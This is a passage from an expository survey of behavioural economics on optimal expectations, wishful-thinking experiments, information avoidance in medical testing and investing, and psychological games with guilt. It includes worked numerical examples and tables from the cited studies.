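Anticipation is the only reason for bias in this model. An agent with accurate beliefs already makes the choices that maximise well-being, so a bias that changes those choices can only make outcomes worse. Other models add another motive, such as self-confidence that helps a person persevere.

### Why a small bias pays

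Brunnermeier and Parker show that a small optimistic bias usually brings a first-order gain and only a second-order cost. Let b be the bias, the amount by which the agent's belief in a good outcome exceeds the true probability. Let V(b) be the true expected utility of the act that the agent chooses with that bias. An unbiased agent chooses the best act, so V is at its highest when b is zero. A smooth curve is flat at its peak, so for small b

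V(b) ≈ V(0) − cb²/2

where c measures how costly mistakes are. Anticipation is not at a peak when b is zero, so it rises roughly in proportion to b. Halving a small bias therefore halves the gain but quarters the cost, and some bias is always small enough to be worthwhile.

The following is a simplified illustration and not Brunnermeier and Parker's own model. Suppose each unit of bias adds k to anticipatory utility. Then

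net gain = kb − cb²/2

The slope of this expression is k − cb, so the net gain is largest when b = k/c. If k is 0.2 and c is 1, the best bias is 0.2.

| Bias | Gain in anticipation | Loss from worse decisions | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.045 | 0.015 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

If mistakes do four times as much harm, c rises to 4 and the best bias falls to 0.05. If mistakes do no harm, the agent should be as optimistic as the four restrictions allow.

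The argument applies only to decisions that change smoothly with belief, such as how much to invest, and not to yes-or-no decisions. For example, a developer might get enjoyment equal to k times their believed probability that a program is correct, and ship only if that probability is above two thirds. If the true probability is 0.5, the developer can raise the belief to two thirds without loss, because the program still doesn't ship. Any further optimism leads to shipping, which loses 0.5 on average. Moving from two thirds to certainty adds only k/3 in enjoyment, so the best belief is two thirds unless k is above 1.5.

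### Investors, savers and insurance

In Brunnermeier and Parker's main example, an investor divides money between a safe asset and a risky one. If the risky asset has the higher expected return, an investor with accurate beliefs buys some of it, while an investor with optimal expectations either buys more or bets against it. An investor who bets against the asset is still optimistic about their own portfolio, because they profit if the asset falls and can look forward to that. Such investors may also buy an asset that loses money on average if, like a lottery ticket, it offers a small chance of a very large gain.

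Identical people can therefore end up with opposite beliefs. In one numerical example, a risky asset gains 20 percent with probability 0.75 and loses 60 percent with probability 0.25. Its expected return is zero, so investors with accurate beliefs don't hold it. With optimal expectations, the price is 1.4 percent lower. At that price, 78 percent of investors believe the chance of a gain is 0.82 and buy the asset, while the other 22 percent believe it is 0.38 and bet against it. Both beliefs give the same well-being.

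In another example, a person decides each year how much to spend and how much to save. The person overestimates future income, spends too much early on and has to cut back later. Each year's income is, on average, lower than expected, but the person blames bad luck and keeps the original belief. The bias is smaller for someone with a long life ahead, because overspending could then do more damage.

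Optimal beliefs also depend on the options available. Suppose this person can exchange all future income for a fixed sum equal to its expected value. If income is not very risky, the best beliefs are optimistic, and the person refuses the offer because it looks too low. If income is very risky, the best beliefs are realistic enough that the person accepts. Someone who accepts is less happy at first than someone who never had the choice and could stay optimistic, but is happier on average later.

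*Optimistic versus Pessimistic* (Chen, 2013) reports the economist Ran Spiegler's 2008 objection that this makes choices inconsistent. Suppose a bookmaker also offers the bettor above a larger bet that pays 2 if the horse wins and costs 3 if it loses. A bettor who is certain of winning would now choose the larger bet, which loses 2.5 on average and reduces well-being to −0.25. The bettor would choose the smaller bet only if they put the chance of winning at two thirds or less, and even at two thirds it gives a well-being of about −0.23. The best belief is now one that leads to no bet. Adding an option that the bettor doesn't take has therefore stopped them from taking the original one, which standard theories of rational choice rule out.

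### What a conclusive test takes away

Evidence can harm an agent with optimal expectations in a way that it does not harm an agent with honest beliefs. Suppose a patient has a 0.5 chance of being healthy, no decision depends on it, and anticipatory utility equals the believed probability of health. An honest patient is then indifferent to a test. A patient with optimal expectations believes that she is certainly healthy, so her anticipatory utility is 1. A conclusive test would reduce this to 0.5 on average, because she could no longer choose what to believe. A bad result makes health impossible, and the fourth restriction then forces her belief down to zero. The test would raise her well-being only if it improved her later outcomes enough to make up for this loss.

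Weaker evidence need not cause this loss. The four restrictions don't require the patient to interpret a result correctly, so if a bad scan leaves any chance that she is healthy, she can still believe she is well. A test that can prove she is healthy but cannot prove she is ill therefore causes her no loss. Honest patients with a concave utility of belief, by contrast, lose some anticipatory utility from any test that changes their beliefs.

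The patient would not necessarily refuse the conclusive test, because she is already sure that she is healthy and expects a good result. Brunnermeier and Parker acknowledge in their conclusion that their agents can be better off without information but would not choose to avoid it, because they take their own beliefs as given. Someone else can withhold information from them, as when a friend tells them that they will get birthday presents but not what the presents are. Chen also reports Spiegler's proof that the agent in the 2005 model is never averse to information, because a signal that leaves some uncertainty does not restrict what the agent can believe.

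The patient might still skip the test if it took any effort, since she thinks she has nothing to learn from it. But information avoidance means declining even free information. To explain that, the model must include a patient who at some level expects bad news and knows that a result would end her optimism. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2011) argue in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* that a model of optimal expectations can explain low rates of testing for Huntington's disease.

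### Who chooses the beliefs

An agent that knew it had chosen a belief for pleasure would have reason to doubt it. It could even correct for its own optimism and recover the true probability. In the simplified illustration, it could do this by subtracting k/c from its belief, if it knew k and c. Yet some process has to take the true probabilities into account, because the best bias depends on how much harm mistakes actually do.

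Brunnermeier and Parker reply that the process is "hard-wired and subconscious". People are unaware that their beliefs may be biased, so they cannot correct for the bias. They suggest that people may begin with an optimistic guess, such as that a paper will be easy to write, and then examine it more carefully if a mistake would have serious consequences. Selective memory could also contribute, since people who remember good outcomes more easily will expect more of them. Brunnermeier and Parker call this account speculative, but point out that weather forecasters and professional odds-makers, who have much to lose from error, make very accurate predictions.

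This answers the charge of contradiction, since one part of the mind can respond to facts that another part never considers. It is less convincing as evidence that the bias is optimal. An automatic process might have developed to suit the harm that optimism usually does and be unable to adjust to the stakes of a particular decision. People would then be biased even where the bias harms them, and k/c would poorly predict its size. Brunnermeier and Parker's account implies that higher stakes should make beliefs more accurate, which experiments can test.

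*Priors and Desires* offers a rival model without this balancing, in which an outcome seems more likely when it would bring a higher payoff, however harmful a mistake would be. Someone who plans a picnic becomes more confident of good weather, while someone who stays at home has no stake in the weather and so forecasts it without this bias. Because deciding to go makes good weather seem more likely, and that belief in turn supports going, the decision and the belief must be consistent with each other.

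Disappointment can also make pessimism optimal. In Chen's 2013 model, people compare the outcome with what they expected, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Optimism therefore increases later disappointment, and this effect, like the gain in anticipation, is first-order. If each unit of bias adds d to expected disappointment, the best bias in the simplified illustration becomes (k − d)/c, which is negative when d exceeds k. Disappointment matters more when success is unlikely, so the model predicts optimism about likely successes and pessimism about unlikely ones. The model also fits a 1996 experiment in which students' forecasts of their exam marks became pessimistic as the results approached.

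### Experiments on wishful thinking

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, tested whether people distort their beliefs to feel less anxious. In their first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam saw a striped pattern for 0.15 seconds and had to report whether it tilted left or right. In each trial, a tilt in one of the two directions meant a one-third chance of an electric shock within eight seconds. Participants' answers did not affect the shock, and they could earn more by being accurate, so they had no material reason to favour either direction.

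Engelmann and colleagues measured wishful thinking as the difference in accuracy between harmless and threatening patterns. Accuracy was about 72 percent for harmless patterns and 69 percent for threatening ones. Four online experiments used money instead of shocks. In one, participants could look at 100 dots for up to 40 seconds before judging whether most were red or blue.

| Outcome at stake | Task | Participants | Wishful thinking, in percentage points |
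|---|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | One tilted pattern | 60 | 4 |
| Loss of money | One tilted pattern | 221 | 17 |
| Loss of money | Eight tilted patterns in a row | 426 | 4 |
| Loss of money | Red and blue dots | 407 | 8 |
| Loss of money | One tilted pattern | 300 | 14 |
| Gain of money | One tilted pattern | 300 | −5 |

The last two rows show the two halves of the fifth experiment, which offered the same possible earnings but described them differently. People who could gain money leaned slightly towards the unwelcome answer. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that some of them were hedging, because the payment for a correct answer would soften the disappointment of not winning. They also think that anxiety about losses distorts beliefs more than hope for gains does, which would help explain the mixed results of earlier experiments, most of which offered gains.

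Participants in the first experiment also reported how confident they were. On average, they put the probability that they had seen a threatening pattern at 48.6 percent, when the true rate was 50 percent. The gap is small but statistically significant. Paying more attention to some patterns than to others cannot explain it, because a Bayesian's average belief would still equal the prior.

Engelmann and colleagues began with a model much like the simplified illustration. In it, the best bias is

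b = σqZ / (M + 2λ)

Here σ measures how much anxiety matters to the person, q is the chance of a shock after a threatening pattern, and Z is how bad the shock is. M is the prize for accuracy, and λ measures the mental effort of self-deception, which is greater when the evidence is clearer. The numerator is k and the denominator is c. Wishful thinking should therefore increase with the size of the threat and decrease with the prize and the clarity of the evidence.

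Only the prediction about clarity was well supported. Wishful thinking was stronger for patterns that were harder to identify in all four experiments that tested this. Raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 made people report more anxiety but had no significant effect on their wishful thinking. In the first three experiments, larger prizes did not reduce it either, although the largest prize was 200 times the smallest. People took longer to answer and reported concentrating harder for larger prizes, so they did notice them. In the second experiment, which had the strongest bias, wishful thinking about threatening patterns cost people up to about £0.87 on average when the prize was £8.

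Larger prizes reduced wishful thinking only when effort could improve the evidence. In the experiment with dots, which participants could count, larger prizes reduced it among those who said they sometimes counted, but not among the 53 percent who never did. Engelmann and colleagues therefore propose that people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit but not beyond it, and that clearer evidence lowers the limit. This supports Brunnermeier and Parker's premise that people believe what makes them feel better, but counts against the idea that they weigh the pleasure of each extra bit of bias against its drawbacks.

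Earlier experiments also give little support to that idea. In an unpublished 2011 study by Guy Mayraz, participants saw charts of an asset's past prices and had to predict a later price. Those who would earn more from a high price made higher predictions, and larger rewards for accuracy did not reduce the bias. A 2022 replication by Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez found pessimism instead. In 2019, Coutts found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks, and higher rewards did not reduce it. In a 2012 study by Simmons and Massey, rewards of up to $50 did not correct football fans' optimism about their own team. However, Zimmermann found in 2020 that rewards reduced bias in what people remembered.

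### Asymmetric updating

People might also protect pleasant beliefs by giving too little weight to bad news. Tali Sharot and colleagues reported this asymmetric updating in 2011 and 2012 studies of people's beliefs about future events in their lives. Critics replied in 2016 and 2022 that ordinary Bayesian updating could explain the results. Engelmann and colleagues add that these studies did not experimentally vary people's reasons for wanting to hold a belief.

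Even an unbiased person who follows Bayes's rule can change a belief more after good news than after bad news. Suppose someone believes they have a 0.3 chance of avoiding an illness, and they take a test that is right three quarters of the time. A good result raises the belief by about 0.26, but a bad result lowers it by only 0.175. Someone who starts at 0.7 shows the opposite pattern. To detect bias, a researcher must therefore compare each person's new belief with the one Bayes's rule gives.

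Möbius and colleagues found asymmetric updating that did depart from Bayes's rule when the news concerned people's view of themselves. Follow-up studies have had mixed results, and this bias may have more to do with self-image than with anticipation. In 2021, Barron found no asymmetry in how people updated their beliefs about the chance of winning money. Buser, Gerhards and van der Weele gave people news about themselves in three tasks and found that a person's asymmetry in one task did not correlate significantly with their asymmetry in another. Wishful thinking was more stable in Engelmann and colleagues' experiments, with a correlation of about 0.5 between the two halves of a person's trials.

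Most of these studies rely on people's reported beliefs. Salonia shows how a researcher could instead infer preferences, beliefs and updating rules from people's choices, even when they do not follow Bayes's rule. People choose between sets of options that become available later, depending on what happens in the meantime. Experiments using such choices could test for both distorted beliefs and information avoidance.

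## Information avoidance in people

Most evidence on information avoidance comes from everyday choices, such as whether to take a medical test or log in to an investment account. Researchers first have to distinguish people who do not want to know from people who have another reason for not finding out.

### What counts as avoidance

Golman and colleagues set two conditions for information avoidance. The person must know that the information is available, and must either have free access to it or be willing to decline it even if access were free. A teacher who never reads her students' ratings meets both conditions if she knows that the ratings exist and could open them in a minute, even if she doesn't know whether they are good or bad.

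The second condition rules out people who are only saving money. Someone who skips an expensive medical test may dislike the price, the possible result or both, or may use the price as an excuse. The condition also rules out behavior explained by rational inattention, the theory that people treat attention as a scarce resource and direct it where it most improves their decisions. An investor who ignores a company's accounts because they would take a day to read is saving effort, and would read them if that took no effort. The clearest evidence of avoidance therefore comes from people who give up money to stay uninformed.

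### How people avoid information

The simplest way to avoid information is not to look at it. Golman and colleagues describe a survey of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV, in which 18 percent of those who had taken a test never returned for the result. Of those who didn't return, 23 percent said they were afraid of the result, which is about 4 percent of everyone who took the test. The others may have had ordinary reasons for not returning, or may not have wanted to admit their fear.

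People can also ignore information that is in front of them. In a 1967 study, Brock and Balloun played speeches obscured by static, which listeners could clear by pressing a button. Smokers cleared more static from a speech denying that smoking causes cancer than from one asserting it, and non-smokers did the opposite.

A third method is biased interpretation. Babcock and colleagues asked people to read materials from a legal case, predict the judge's ruling and then negotiate a settlement. Some learned whether they would represent the plaintiff or the defendant before reading, and others learned afterwards. Those who learned their side first made more biased predictions, even though they were paid for accuracy. They also failed to settle more often.

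The fourth method of avoiding information is forgetting it. Shu and Gino found in 2012 that people who had cheated on a task remembered less of a moral code than others did, even when they could earn money by remembering it.

Golman and colleagues treat self-handicapping as a special case of information avoidance. Berglas and Jones gave some participants insoluble problems, told them that they had done well, and then offered them a choice of drugs before a second test. These participants were more likely than others to choose a drug that would impair their performance. The drug let them fail the second test without learning that their first success was luck.

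Of these methods, biased interpretation and forgetting require some control over beliefs, as in the models of optimal expectations.

### Testing for Huntington's disease

The study of Huntington's disease by Oster and colleagues measured what people believed and whether they took a test. The disease usually begins between the ages of 30 and 50 and causes involuntary movements, mental decline and early death. No treatment slows it. A child of someone with the disease has a 50 percent chance of inheriting the gene expansion that causes it, and everyone who inherits the expansion will develop the disease unless they die of something else first. Since 1993, a blood test has been able to show with certainty who carries it. The laboratory charges $200 to $300, and counselling may double the cost. The result could help people decide when to have children, how much to save and when to retire.

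The data came from 1,001 people at risk in the United States and Canada, whom doctors followed between 1999 and 2010. When they joined, none had taken the test and none showed signs of the disease. About every nine months, they answered questions about their lives and had a neurological examination. The examiner then rated how likely they were to have the disease, but did not tell them the rating.

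About 7 percent of the participants took the test during the study, and about 5 percent did so before they had any signs. Neither money nor time seems to have been the main reason for refusing. When they joined, 60 percent said that a preference for living with uncertainty was an important reason for not taking the test, while 20 percent mentioned money and 8 percent time. In Canada, where public health care removes the fear of losing insurance, about 7 percent took the test, compared with 5 percent in the United States.

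Participants also estimated their own chance of carrying the expansion. For some untested people, the examiner was at least 99 percent confident, based on their signs, that they had the disease. These people put their chance of carrying the expansion at 52 percent on average, and 11 percent of them said they had no chance. Across the whole sample, perceived risk was only about one percentage point higher for every ten-point increase in actual risk. Some participants may not have noticed signs that a trained examiner could see.

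Untested people also lived much as non-carriers did. The table shows how much more often each group reported an event in the past year than people who were sure they did not carry the expansion. The figures are in percentage points and are adjusted for age, sex and education. The people with the strongest signs had at least a 98 percent chance of carrying the expansion.

| Event | Untested, no signs | Untested, strongest signs | Sure they carry the expansion |
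|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy (own or partner's), under 40 | 5 | 12 | 21 |
| Marriage, if unmarried | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| Retirement | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| Major financial change | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| Change in recreation | −4 | 6 | 14 |

If people had acted on their actual risk, those with the strongest signs would have resembled the people in the last column, who were sure they carried the expansion. They came closest in pregnancies. Across all five events, those with the strongest signs were only about 2 points above the non-carriers, which could be chance, while those who were sure were 11 points above. The last column is based on a small group, and the participants overall were volunteers, mostly women and unusually well educated.

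### Chosen beliefs or a dislike of news

The participants' refusals could come from a plain dislike of news, as with a concave utility of belief, or from a wish to keep a chosen belief. Oster and colleagues favour the second explanation, partly because people were more likely to take the test when their risk was higher. In the groups they used to fit their model, the testing rate was 1.5 percent among people with no signs and 4.6 percent among those with the strongest signs. People also tended to take the test after their signs worsened.

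Their version of optimal expectations has three stages. A person with a true risk p first decides whether to take the test, then chooses how to live, and finally turns out to be ill or healthy. Health is worth 1 and illness 0. Someone who lives in a way that suits the wrong state loses m. Anticipation has weight δ, and the test has a practical cost C. An untested person can believe that they are healthy and live accordingly, while a tested person knows the truth. This gives

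untested = δ + (1 − p) − pm

tested = δ(1 − p) + (1 − p) − C

value of the test = p(m − δ) − C

The test takes away the pleasure of false hope, which is worth δ to someone who is ill, but it also prevents a mistake that would do them harm m. If δ is larger than m, the person refuses even a free test at every level of risk. If m is slightly larger, the value of the test grows with the risk. For example, let m be 0.9, δ be 0.8 and the test's cost C be 0.06. At a risk of 50 percent, the test is worth 0.05, less than its cost, so the person declines it. At 90 percent, it is worth 0.09 and the person accepts. Without a test, this person would live as if healthy until the risk reached 92 percent. A population with both kinds of people would have a low testing rate that rises with risk.

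The people in this version decide whether to take the test based on their true risk, before they choose what to believe. They can therefore choose to avoid information, unlike Brunnermeier and Parker's own agents.

Oster and colleagues compare this with a model in which people have accurate beliefs but dislike news. Anticipatory utility in this model includes the term −b(p − ½)², so a test lowers it by bp(1 − p) on average. This loss is largest at a risk of 50 percent and is the same at 10 and 90 percent. If mistakes in both directions are equally harmful, the total value of the test is also the same at 10 and 90 percent. The data do not show this symmetry. As people without signs age from 25 to 55, their risk of carrying the expansion falls from about 47 percent to 10 percent, but their testing rate did not change systematically. Only increases in risk above 50 percent seemed to prompt people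 to take the test.

People in the second model would also start living as carriers once their risk passed 50 percent. To explain why real people at 90 percent risk still lived as non-carriers, the model must assume that preparing for an illness that never comes is at least nine times as harmful as failing to prepare for one that does. Oster and colleagues asked 300 people from the general population whether they would rather marry, have children and retire too early or too late. The answers were fairly evenly divided.

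The reported beliefs are stronger evidence than the testing rates. A dislike of news could also make testing rise with risk, given suitable assumptions about how much harm mistakes do, but no model with accurate beliefs can explain why people with unmistakable signs put their risk at 52 percent. Optimal expectations does not fit these beliefs exactly either, because it predicts that people who live as non-carriers will put their risk at zero, and the answers clustered around 40 percent. The wishful-thinking model in *Priors and Desires* fits gradual changes in belief better, although in that model only practical drawbacks keep people from taking the test.

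Confirmatory testing gives some further support to the theory of optimal expectations. Among participants who acknowledged their symptoms, 30 percent had taken the test, as had 75 percent of another group of patients. These people already knew what the result would be, so testing could not take away their hope, although they also had little left to decide.

### Impaired awareness

Huntington's disease can itself prevent people from recognising their symptoms. Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, argue that this may explain part of what looks like chosen optimism. This lack of awareness, called anosognosia, results from brain damage. In its most striking form, a paralysed patient seems unaware of the paralysis. Huntington's disease damages the brain regions that researchers have linked to anosognosia.

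Two studies found that patients with Huntington's disease underestimated their own difficulties but accurately judged the same abilities in others. Another found reduced awareness in undiagnosed carriers, most of whom were at least ten years from a diagnosis. In a 2013 study that followed people who knew they were carriers, half of those who developed visible symptoms were unaware of them at first. Those who were unaware were less likely to report depression.

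Impaired awareness explains two results better than optimal expectations does. The model predicts that as their true risk rises, people will eventually stop believing they are healthy, so the share who report no risk should never increase. In the data of Oster and colleagues, that share was highest among people with the most visible signs. The model also assumes that a conclusive test forces people to accept the truth, but many patients who know they carry the expansion still fail to notice their symptoms. Oster and colleagues considered whether mental decline had confused some participants and replied that confusion would not consistently lower their estimates, an objection that does not apply to impaired awareness.

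Klinowski and Paulsen accept that optimal expectations may still describe people who do not carry the expansion, since the disease has not damaged their brains. Impaired awareness is also unlikely to explain why the 60 percent said, before they had any signs, that they preferred uncertainty. Nor does it explain why testing became more common as signs developed, since people who do not notice their symptoms have less reason to take a test.

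It also cannot explain why people avoid tests for other conditions. Oster and colleagues cite a study of a gene that raises the risk of breast cancer, in which 40 percent of people who had given blood for the test declined the result, although it was free and they were already at a counselling session. In Malawi, the economist Rebecca Thornton offered people money to collect their HIV results, and about 20 percent still did not collect them. She later found that, two years after learning they were HIV-positive, about 70 percent of people reported little or no likelihood of having the virus. Some may have distrusted the test, but the finding casts doubt on the assumption that nobody can remain optimistic after a conclusive result.

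The effect of risk on avoidance also varies between studies. In several, women with more relatives affected by breast cancer were more likely to take a genetic test. But Golman and colleagues cite research in which women with worsening breast symptoms waited longer to see a doctor than women whose symptoms were stable or fading. Testing rose with risk in the Huntington data, but this may therefore not hold for other diseases.

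### Paying to avoid a herpes test

Ganguly and Tasoff (2016), in *Fantasy and Dread*, tested whether people would give up money to avoid a medical test result. Their 194 participants, mostly students, first read about two forms of the herpes virus. Type 1 usually causes cold sores and type 2 usually causes genital herpes, which 93 percent of participants considered worse. Neither has a cure, but drugs can reduce outbreaks and the risk of infecting a partner.

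Participants then made a series of choices. In one, they could take a test for type 1 and earn $11, or skip it and earn $1. In another, they could skip the test and earn $11, or take it and earn $1. Two more repeated these choices for type 2. Each participant had about a one in ten chance of having blood drawn and one of their choices carried out.

The design removed several other reasons for refusing. People who chose no test still had their blood drawn, so fear of needles could not explain the choice. They then had to pour the blood down a sink, according to the public broadcaster KPBS (2014). An independent laboratory would send the results confidentially, and a doctor would offer free counseling to anyone who tested positive.

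| Choice | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up $10 to avoid the test | 6.7% | 11.9% |
| Gave up $10 to take the test | 22.7% | 25.3% |

About twice as many people paid to learn whether they had type 2 as paid not to. *Fantasy and Dread* states in its abstract that people were three times as likely to avoid the test for type 2 as the test for type 1. That figure covers only the participants who made these choices before a separate lottery experiment. Among them, 5 percent avoided the type 1 test and 16 percent avoided the type 2 test. In the full sample, the ratio is less than two to one.

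The participants' explanations are mixed. Of the 25 people who paid to avoid at least one test, 60 percent later said they would like to know whether they had herpes. Some may have changed their minds or answered carelessly. Of those who said they would rather not know, nine out of ten said a positive result would cause unnecessary stress. The evidence that people avoid a test more when they fear the disease more is also weaker than the main result suggests. When Ganguly and Tasoff asked 236 people about two invented diseases, 16 percent avoided the test for the less frightening one and 15 percent avoided the test for the more frightening one.

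In the lottery experiment, each participant received two sealed envelopes, one with a 10 percent chance of containing $10 and the other with a 10 percent chance of containing $100. They could pay 50 cents to open an envelope at once or to leave it closed until the end of the session. For the $10 envelope, 18 percent paid to open it and 36 percent paid to wait. For the $100 envelope, 43 percent paid to open it and 25 percent paid to wait. Overall, 83 percent paid to change when they learned the result of at least one lottery, even though they could not use the information.

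In a replication with 99 people, only 34 percent did so. This time the participants could see the money and rolled dice to decide whether they had won. Ganguly and Tasoff suspect that they chose more frugally because an experimenter was close by. If so, having an experimenter nearby strongly affects how often people pay to obtain or delay information in the laboratory.

### Feedback on intelligence and looks

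People may also refuse information about themselves after initial bad news. In an experiment reported in *The Good News-Bad News Effect* (Eil and Rao, 2011), participants either took an intelligence test or had other participants rate their attractiveness. They then received private hints about their final result and predicted that result for money. People whose early hints were worse than they had expected were less likely to ask for the full result, and some paid not to receive it.

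The feedback also affected how people updated their beliefs. After good news, their predictions were fairly close to what Bayes's rule would give. After bad news, they gave too little weight to the strength of the evidence, and their predictions were much less consistent. In a neutral task, good and bad signals had the same effect on both updating and the demand for information.

Coutts found no difference in how people updated on news about themselves, news about money and news that was neither good nor bad. Their updating was asymmetric in all three settings, so the wish to think well of oneself cannot fully explain the asymmetry. This casts doubt on biased interpretation as a general response to bad news, but it does not explain why Eil and Rao's participants turned down further feedback.

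### Investors who look away

Investors tend to check their portfolios less often when the market is down, a pattern that Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi named the ostrich effect in 2009. *Financial Attention* (Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2015) studied this using daily login records from 2007 and 2008 for accounts at the American investment company Vanguard. Logins fell by 9.5 percent after market declines. They also fell when investors in general expected share prices to be volatile, although information might be more useful at such times.

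Investors looking for bargains would log in more after a fall, which is the opposite of the ostrich effect. Differences between investors also suggest that feelings play a part. The ostrich effect was weaker in people who held more bonds than shares, and people who held only bonds logged in more often when shares were down. A fall in shares was not bad news for them, and may have made them feel better about their choice. Investors with a strong ostrich effect in 2007 also tended to have one in 2008, so it seems to be a fairly stable trait.

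Avoiding information does not always harm investors. Sicherman and colleagues found that investors who showed a strong ostrich effect traded less in falling markets, which may have kept them from selling in a panic.

Investors who stop checking their accounts after the market falls could be avoiding news, because a market index gives them only a rough idea of how their own shares have done. *Attention Utility* (Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues, 2025) examines whether investors also avoid looking at losses they already know about. It uses several years of records from Barclays Stockbroking, a large British trading platform, which show each customer's daily logins and exact shareholdings. Customers logged in more often when a share they had recently bought had gained value than when it had lost value, even after allowing for movements in the whole market.

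This difference persisted when the market was closed. Customers who logged in on a Saturday were more likely to log in again on Sunday if their recent purchase had gained on Friday, even though there was nothing new to see. Customers with a recent loss also bought and sold fewer of their other shares, almost entirely because they logged in less.

In the first of three experiments, Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues asked investors to name their most valuable shareholding. They then emailed each investor a summary of how that share had performed over six months and offered payment for answering further questions about it. People whose share had gained were 20.8 percent more likely to respond than those whose share had lost, so some investors gave up money to avoid thinking about a loss they had just read about. In the second experiment, doubling the payment raised the response rate by less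 than having a winning share did. In the third, offering new information about the share made little difference.

These results are difficult to explain with models in which utility depends only on beliefs or changes in belief, because looking again at a known loss doesn't change what a person believes. They fit information-gap theory better, because it also makes utility depend on attention. They also suggest that some apparent information avoidance is a wish not to dwell on something, although Golman and colleagues count that as avoidance too.

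### People who seek bad news

Some investors do not avoid checking their accounts when the market falls. Sicherman and colleagues mention mixed results from a smaller sample of investors, who checked their accounts more often after both rises and daily falls in the market, including at weekends.

Bad news can also be welcome when it supports what someone already believes. Golman and colleagues describe an online experiment in which people read two estimates, one after the other, of how much temperatures in the United States would rise by 2100. Those who strongly believed in climate change adjusted their own estimates more when the second figure was worse than when it was better. Those with a weak belief responded only to the better figure.

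Usefulness and curiosity can also outweigh fear. Of the participants in the herpes study who wanted to know their status, 76 percent said they did not want to infect others by accident. In a 2010 experiment by Eliaz and Schotter, people paid to learn a fact that could not change their best choice. *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, by Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, presents a theory in which the demand for information depends on its usefulness, on curiosity and on the wish to attend to pleasant beliefs. So someone who expects bad news will still look if usefulness and curiosity outweigh that wish.

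## Psychological games and ignorance as an excuse

The people in the previous models care about their own beliefs, but many people also care about what others believe. A passenger may leave a large tip because she thinks the driver expects one and would feel guilty about letting him down. Someone else may avoid finding out whether a profitable choice harms a stranger, so that he can make the choice and still think of himself as decent. Economists describe such motives with psychological games, in which payoffs depend on the players' beliefs as well as their actions.

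### Payoffs that depend on beliefs

In an ordinary game, each player's utility depends only on how the game is played. John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti added beliefs in 1989. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009), in *Dynamic psychological games*, write the resulting utility of a player i as

uᵢ(z, mᵢ)

where z is the course of play and mᵢ stands for the beliefs the player holds before play begins. These include beliefs about what the others will do, second-order beliefs, which concern what the others believe, and so on upwards.

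In an equilibrium of such a game, each player's strategy must be the best one given that player's beliefs, and those beliefs must be correct at every level. For example, if A expects B to cooperate, B must intend to cooperate and know that A expects it.

The 1989 paper opens with a woman who can send a man either flowers or chocolates. He likes both, but she enjoys surprising him. If she were certain to send flowers, he would correctly expect them, and she would then rather send chocolates. The same reasoning rules out chocolates. In the only equilibrium, she sends each with equal probability. An ordinary game with finitely many options and only one active player always has an equilibrium in which that player chooses one option with certainty, so no choice of payoffs in such a game could reproduce this result.

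Battigalli and Dufwenberg extended the framework because beliefs held before play cannot capture many emotions. In their version, utility can also depend on beliefs that players update during the game and on other people's beliefs, as when a doctor cares about a patient's anxiety. Plans matter too, because they affect what a person expects. Someone who intends to throw away her winnings does not expect to profit from them, so nobody can disappoint her by withholding them. Their later survey, *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (2020), treats a plan as a player's belief about their own behaviour. The player may fail to carry it out, so others can interpret an unexpected move as a slip.

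### A trust game with guilt

In one of the survey's examples, player A can either stay out, which gives A and player B 5 each, or trust B. If A trusts B, B can either share, which gives them 10 each, or keep the money, which gives B 14 and A nothing. A selfish B would keep the money, so A would stay out, and each would get 5 instead of 10.

Now suppose B feels guilty about letting A down. Write x for the amount B thinks A expected to receive when she trusted him, and θ for the weight he gives to guilt. Then

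utility of sharing = 10

utility of keeping = 14 − θx

B shares if θx is greater than 4. If A thinks B will share with probability q, she expects 10q from trusting, so x can be at most 10. B therefore always keeps the money if the weight θ is below 0.4.

With a weight above 0.4, the game has several equilibria. If A is certain that B will share, and B knows it, then x is 10 and B shares. If A is certain that B will keep the money, and B knows it, then x is 0, B would feel no guilt, and A stays out. B may also be indifferent and share only some of the time. With a weight of 0.5, this happens when q is 0.8, because A then expects 8 and B's guilt of 4 offsets the extra 4 he gets from keeping the money. A still trusts him, since 8 is more than 5.

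B can infer what A expected from her decision. She could have had 5 by staying out, so if she is rational and trusts him, she must expect at least 5. If θ is above 0.8, that expectation is enough to make B share. A can work this out too, so she trusts him and expects 10. This argument uses a belief that B forms after seeing A's move, and the 1989 framework leaves out such beliefs.

| Guilt weight θ | B shares if he thinks A expected more than | Equilibrium outcomes | Outcome if B reasons from A's trust |
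|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 13.3 (impossible) | No trust | No trust |
| 0.5 | 8 | Trust and sharing; trust and sharing 80% of the time; no trust | Not settled |
| 1 | 4 | Trust and sharing; no trust | Trust and sharing |

The inference depends on B taking A's trust as deliberate. If he thinks she meant to stay out and trusted him by mistake, she originally expected a payoff of 5. In this game the threshold is again 0.8, but in other games the two readings can lead to different predictions.

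Guilt of this kind gives B no reason to avoid learning what A expected. Suppose his weight is 0.5 and he thinks she expected either 6 or 10, with equal probability. If he doesn't ask her, keeping the money and sharing it are each worth 10 to him. If he asks first, he keeps the money when she expected 6, which is worth 11, and shares when she expected 10, which is worth 10. Asking adds 0.5 on average. His guilt is proportional to his estimate of her expectation, so the theorem about free information still applies.

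People may want to control what others know. The survey describes an example by Nielsen and Sebald in which Ann could take an exam either the morning after Bob's birthday party or two weeks later. If Bob doesn't know about the later date, he will accept the exam as an excuse for missing the party, so Ann has a reason not to tell him. In a 2006 experiment by Dana, Cain and Dawes, participants could divide $10 with a stranger or take $9 and leave. If they left, the stranger would never learn that there had been anything to divide. About a third took the $9, although they could have kept all $10. Almost nobody took the $9 when the stranger would not have learned about the division either way.

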